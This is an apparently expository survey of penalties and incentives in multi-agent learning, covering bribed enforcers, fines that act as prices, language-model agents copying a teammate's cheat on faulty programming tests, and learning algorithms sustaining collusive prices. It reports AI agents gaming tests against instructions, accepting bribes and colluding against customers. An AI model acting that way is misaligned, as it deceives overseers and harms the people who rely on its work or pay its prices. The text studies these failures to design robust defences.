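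An independent learner wouldn't plan this, but an agent that predicts how others learn could. Zhang and colleagues' steering methods limit the danger by assuming that agents have no regret. An agent that repeatedly refuses a payment of 1.1 to give up a gain of 1 has regret, so under this assumption it can refuse in only a shrinking share of rounds. But the planner can't make an agent satisfy the assumption, and an agent that is deliberately holding out may not satisfy it.

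Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that when agents learn to reward one another using LIO, either the giver or the recipient can end up worse off. In one test, a version of Escape Room, an agent earned only 1.1 for leaving through the door and lost 1 for pulling the lever. Both agents could therefore gain only if the agent leaving through the door gave the one pulling the lever between 1 and 1.1.

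In Chelărescu's experiment, one agent stopped paying its partner once the partner had learned to pull the lever, and the partner kept pulling it without pay. The partner ended up with less than zero, whereas two ordinary learners each earned zero by staying where they were. When Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, the exploitation stopped, but so did cooperation, and both agents went back to earning zero.

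In Cleanup, the harvester paid the cleaner and finished with −60, while the cleaner finished with +100. Two ordinary learners earned about 5 each. When the harvester tried to cut its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The cleaner didn't need to be far-sighted to do this, since any learner may stop cleaning once the payments no longer make it worthwhile. Their total reward still rose from about 10 to 40, so a researcher who looked only at social welfare would have missed the harvester's loss.

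A planner can reduce the gain from holding out by offering every agent the same reward, based on the whole group's behaviour. In a large group, one agent's refusal would barely change the offer. Many agents could still hold out together, and a uniform reward gives some agents more than they need.

An agent can also bribe the enforcer. In the four-agent public goods game where each unit invested returns 0.3 to everyone, a free-rider gains 0.7 by withholding its unit, and each of the other agents loses 0.3. If one of them can fine the others at no cost to itself, the free-rider can offer it a bribe between 0.3 and 0.7 not to. Both are then better off than if the free-rider had invested, while the remaining two agents still lose 0.3 each. In Baltaji and Varshney's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free-riders less when offered a private payment. Automatic fines remove this opportunity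 because no agent decides whether to impose them.

### Fines that become prices

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested what happened when day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for collecting their children late. They recorded late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, when parents were at least 10 minutes late. The fine went to the centre's owner, and the centres dropped it at the start of the 17th week. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures for individual centres.

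| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All 12 weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and didn't fall when it ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, which describes an attempt to replicate the study with surveys, gives the best-known explanation, which is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and so displaced their sense of obligation to the staff.

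This explanation doesn't apply to an agent that only maximises reward, because it has no sense of obligation that a fine could remove. If everything else stays the same, a fine can only make defection less attractive to it.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information, which could apply to some artificial agents. The parents' contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late. Some may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child, then inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. That would also explain why they kept arriving late after the fine ended.

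Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting but believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. Its expected loss is 2, so it cooperates. If the designer then announces that the only penalty is a fine of 0.5, the agent does better to defect. This requires reasoning about penalties the agent hasn't experienced, which a language model can do but an independent learner generally can't. A language model may also have learned something like a sense of obligation from human writing, so both explanations could apply to it. However, Teo found that calling a sanction a fee instead of a punishment had no consistent effect on how much language models contributed.

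A group can be better off when an agent pays a fine and carries on. In Christoffersen and colleagues' traffic task, an ambulance pays other cars to let it go first. If the ambulance gains 5 by passing two cars and each car loses 1, the group is better off when the ambulance pays 2 and passes.

A fine equal to the total harm to others permits actions that benefit the agent more than they harm others. It still deters defection, which by definition harms others by more than the agent gains. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the fine for defecting against a cooperator would be 3. A fine just above 1 also works there, but it would fail to deter an agent that unexpectedly gained 2 by defecting. A fine based on harm avoids this problem because the designer doesn't have to know what each agent gains.

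### Copying another agent's cheating

Defection can spread if agents see others defect. Vaid tested this with language-model agents on programming problems where one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, typically with code that returned the expected wrong answer.

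In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled each submission accepted or rejected, depending on whether the code had passed the visible tests. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

When this model worked alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw a cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. But models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

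Agents copied less when the record showed that a cheat had failed, but many still copied it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. Some might have cheated anyway. In a separate test with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated, rising to 30 of 68 when agents working alone learned that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

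Rejecting a cheat removes the reward for cheating but, unlike a fine, doesn't leave the cheater worse off than an honest agent. In this task, honest code failed the faulty test, so the usual automatic check rejected it too. An agent that cared only about acceptance would therefore lose nothing by trying to cheat.

Suppose acceptance is worth V, an honest agent gets nothing, and the reviewer approves one cheat in 172. With rejection as the only penalty, an agent still gains V/172 on average by cheating. A fine above V/171 for each rejected cheat would turn that gain into an average loss.

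The closest test of a fine added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that K2, the teammate that had cheated, "was penalized". Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. This is weak evidence about fines because the reversal alone may have caused the fall. The agents only read about someone else's penalty, and the models' weights were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have learned from being fined themselves. It also wasn't a social dilemma, since cheating harms whoever relies on the code, not the other agents.

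Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal that the team permits cheating, and the record also contains working code for passing the faulty test. Rejecting the cheat weakens the signal but leaves the code in the record. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents used public punishment to learn what their group disapproved of, but a public record of a punished defection may also teach others how to defect.

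In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings helped, especially early on. When planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12 per cent after three rounds. In a team experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning agents before any is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help,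 but nobody has tested this.

### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

Punishment can also enforce cooperation that harms people outside the group. Suppose two sellers share two customers. Each sale earns 3 at the high price and 2 at the low price, and both customers buy from whichever seller is cheaper.

| | Other charges the high price | Other charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the high price | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
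| Charge the low price | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cutting the price is defection. If only one seller cuts its price, it gains 1, its rival loses 3 and the customers save 2 in total, so the price cut isn't defection if the group includes the customers. If a lower price also brings in new customers, the price cut can raise total welfare.

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that learning algorithms can sustain high prices. Two Q-learners sold similar products, chose from 15 prices and remembered the previous round's prices. They had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing sellers. The figure was 85 per cent in the main setting, and it fell to 64 per cent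 with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their original prices over the next several rounds. The forced cut was usually unprofitable overall. The response looks like a short punishment followed by forgiveness, similar to reciprocal strategies designed by hand.

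Other researchers dispute whether threats explain the high prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that such prices may result from too little exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. Both results suggest that a seller may keep its price high because its estimates for lower prices are out of date. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners could keep cooperating with no memory of past rounds, so they can't have been retaliating.

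But incomplete learning doesn't explain everything. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners with memory can reach a strategy that punishes defection, and Meylahn and Schäfer's learners could keep cooperating even though they never stopped exploring. Incomplete learning and learned punishment probably both occur, with the algorithm's design determining which matters more. A researcher could tell them apart by freezing one seller's strategy and training a new seller against it. If the new seller earns more by undercutting, the frozen strategy posed no effective threat. Customers pay the same high prices either way, but better exploration is likely to lower them only if the cause is incomplete learning.

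Language models can reach high prices much faster. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on GPT-4 charged well above the competitive level after a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Small changes in prompt wording affected how high prices went, seemingly in part because the agents tried to avoid starting a price war.

In the more recent *CoopEval*, two sellers in a traveller's dilemma cooperate by naming high prices, and both repetition and contracts helped them do so. Tewolde and colleagues present this as a success, but the benchmark does not include customers. In a real market, the same behaviour could amount to a cartel, and contracts that make cooperation easier would also make price-fixing easier.

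A platform that hosts the sellers can weaken their threats to punish price cuts. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that a platform can lower prices by steering customers towards sellers that cut their prices, and by protecting those sellers for a while afterwards. In the two-seller example, suppose each seller threatens to charge the low price forever if the other cuts its price. The threat sustains high prices if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. If the platform sends both customers to the price-cutter for one more round, whatever its rival charges, that chance has to be at least 0.71.

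### How to test a penalty for robustness

A penalty that works during training may fail once agents can use any of these tactics. Most of the experiments described so far trained and tested agents in the same group, with the penalty always on and defection easy to detect. A more demanding test would change these conditions one at a time.

1. **Unfamiliar partners.** The researcher freezes the trained agents and pairs them with agents they have never met, including constant defectors, unconditional cooperators and agents trained elsewhere. Each agent's reward should be reported separately, because a good total can hide exploitation. Some partners should also be able to return under new names.
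2. **Agents that adapt to the penalty.** A new agent trains against the frozen system to maximise its own reward, with enough time and information to find weaknesses. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this with their switching agent, and the newcomer learned to cooperate. Where a planner or enforcer can change the incentives, the new agent should be far-sighted enough to hold out for larger payments and, if the setting allows it, able to offer bribes. A separate detector that never triggers fines should measure any hidden defection.
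3. **Noisy detection.** The researcher gradually increases the shares of missed defections and wrongly fined cooperators. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1.5 should work until the gap between the chance of fining a defector and the chance of fining a cooperator falls to two-thirds. If cooperation breaks down much sooner, noise is probably also making it harder for agents to learn.
4. **The penalty switched off.** The agents keep learning after the penalty ends. Whether cooperation survives depends on the game, as it did with Baumann and colleagues' planner. The comparison should include behaviour from before the penalty began, because the day-care centres ended up with more late arrivals than they had at the start.

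Each test should count fines, enforcement costs and the effects on outsiders as well as the agents' rewards from the game. Otherwise, two sellers that punish every price cut could pass all four tests.
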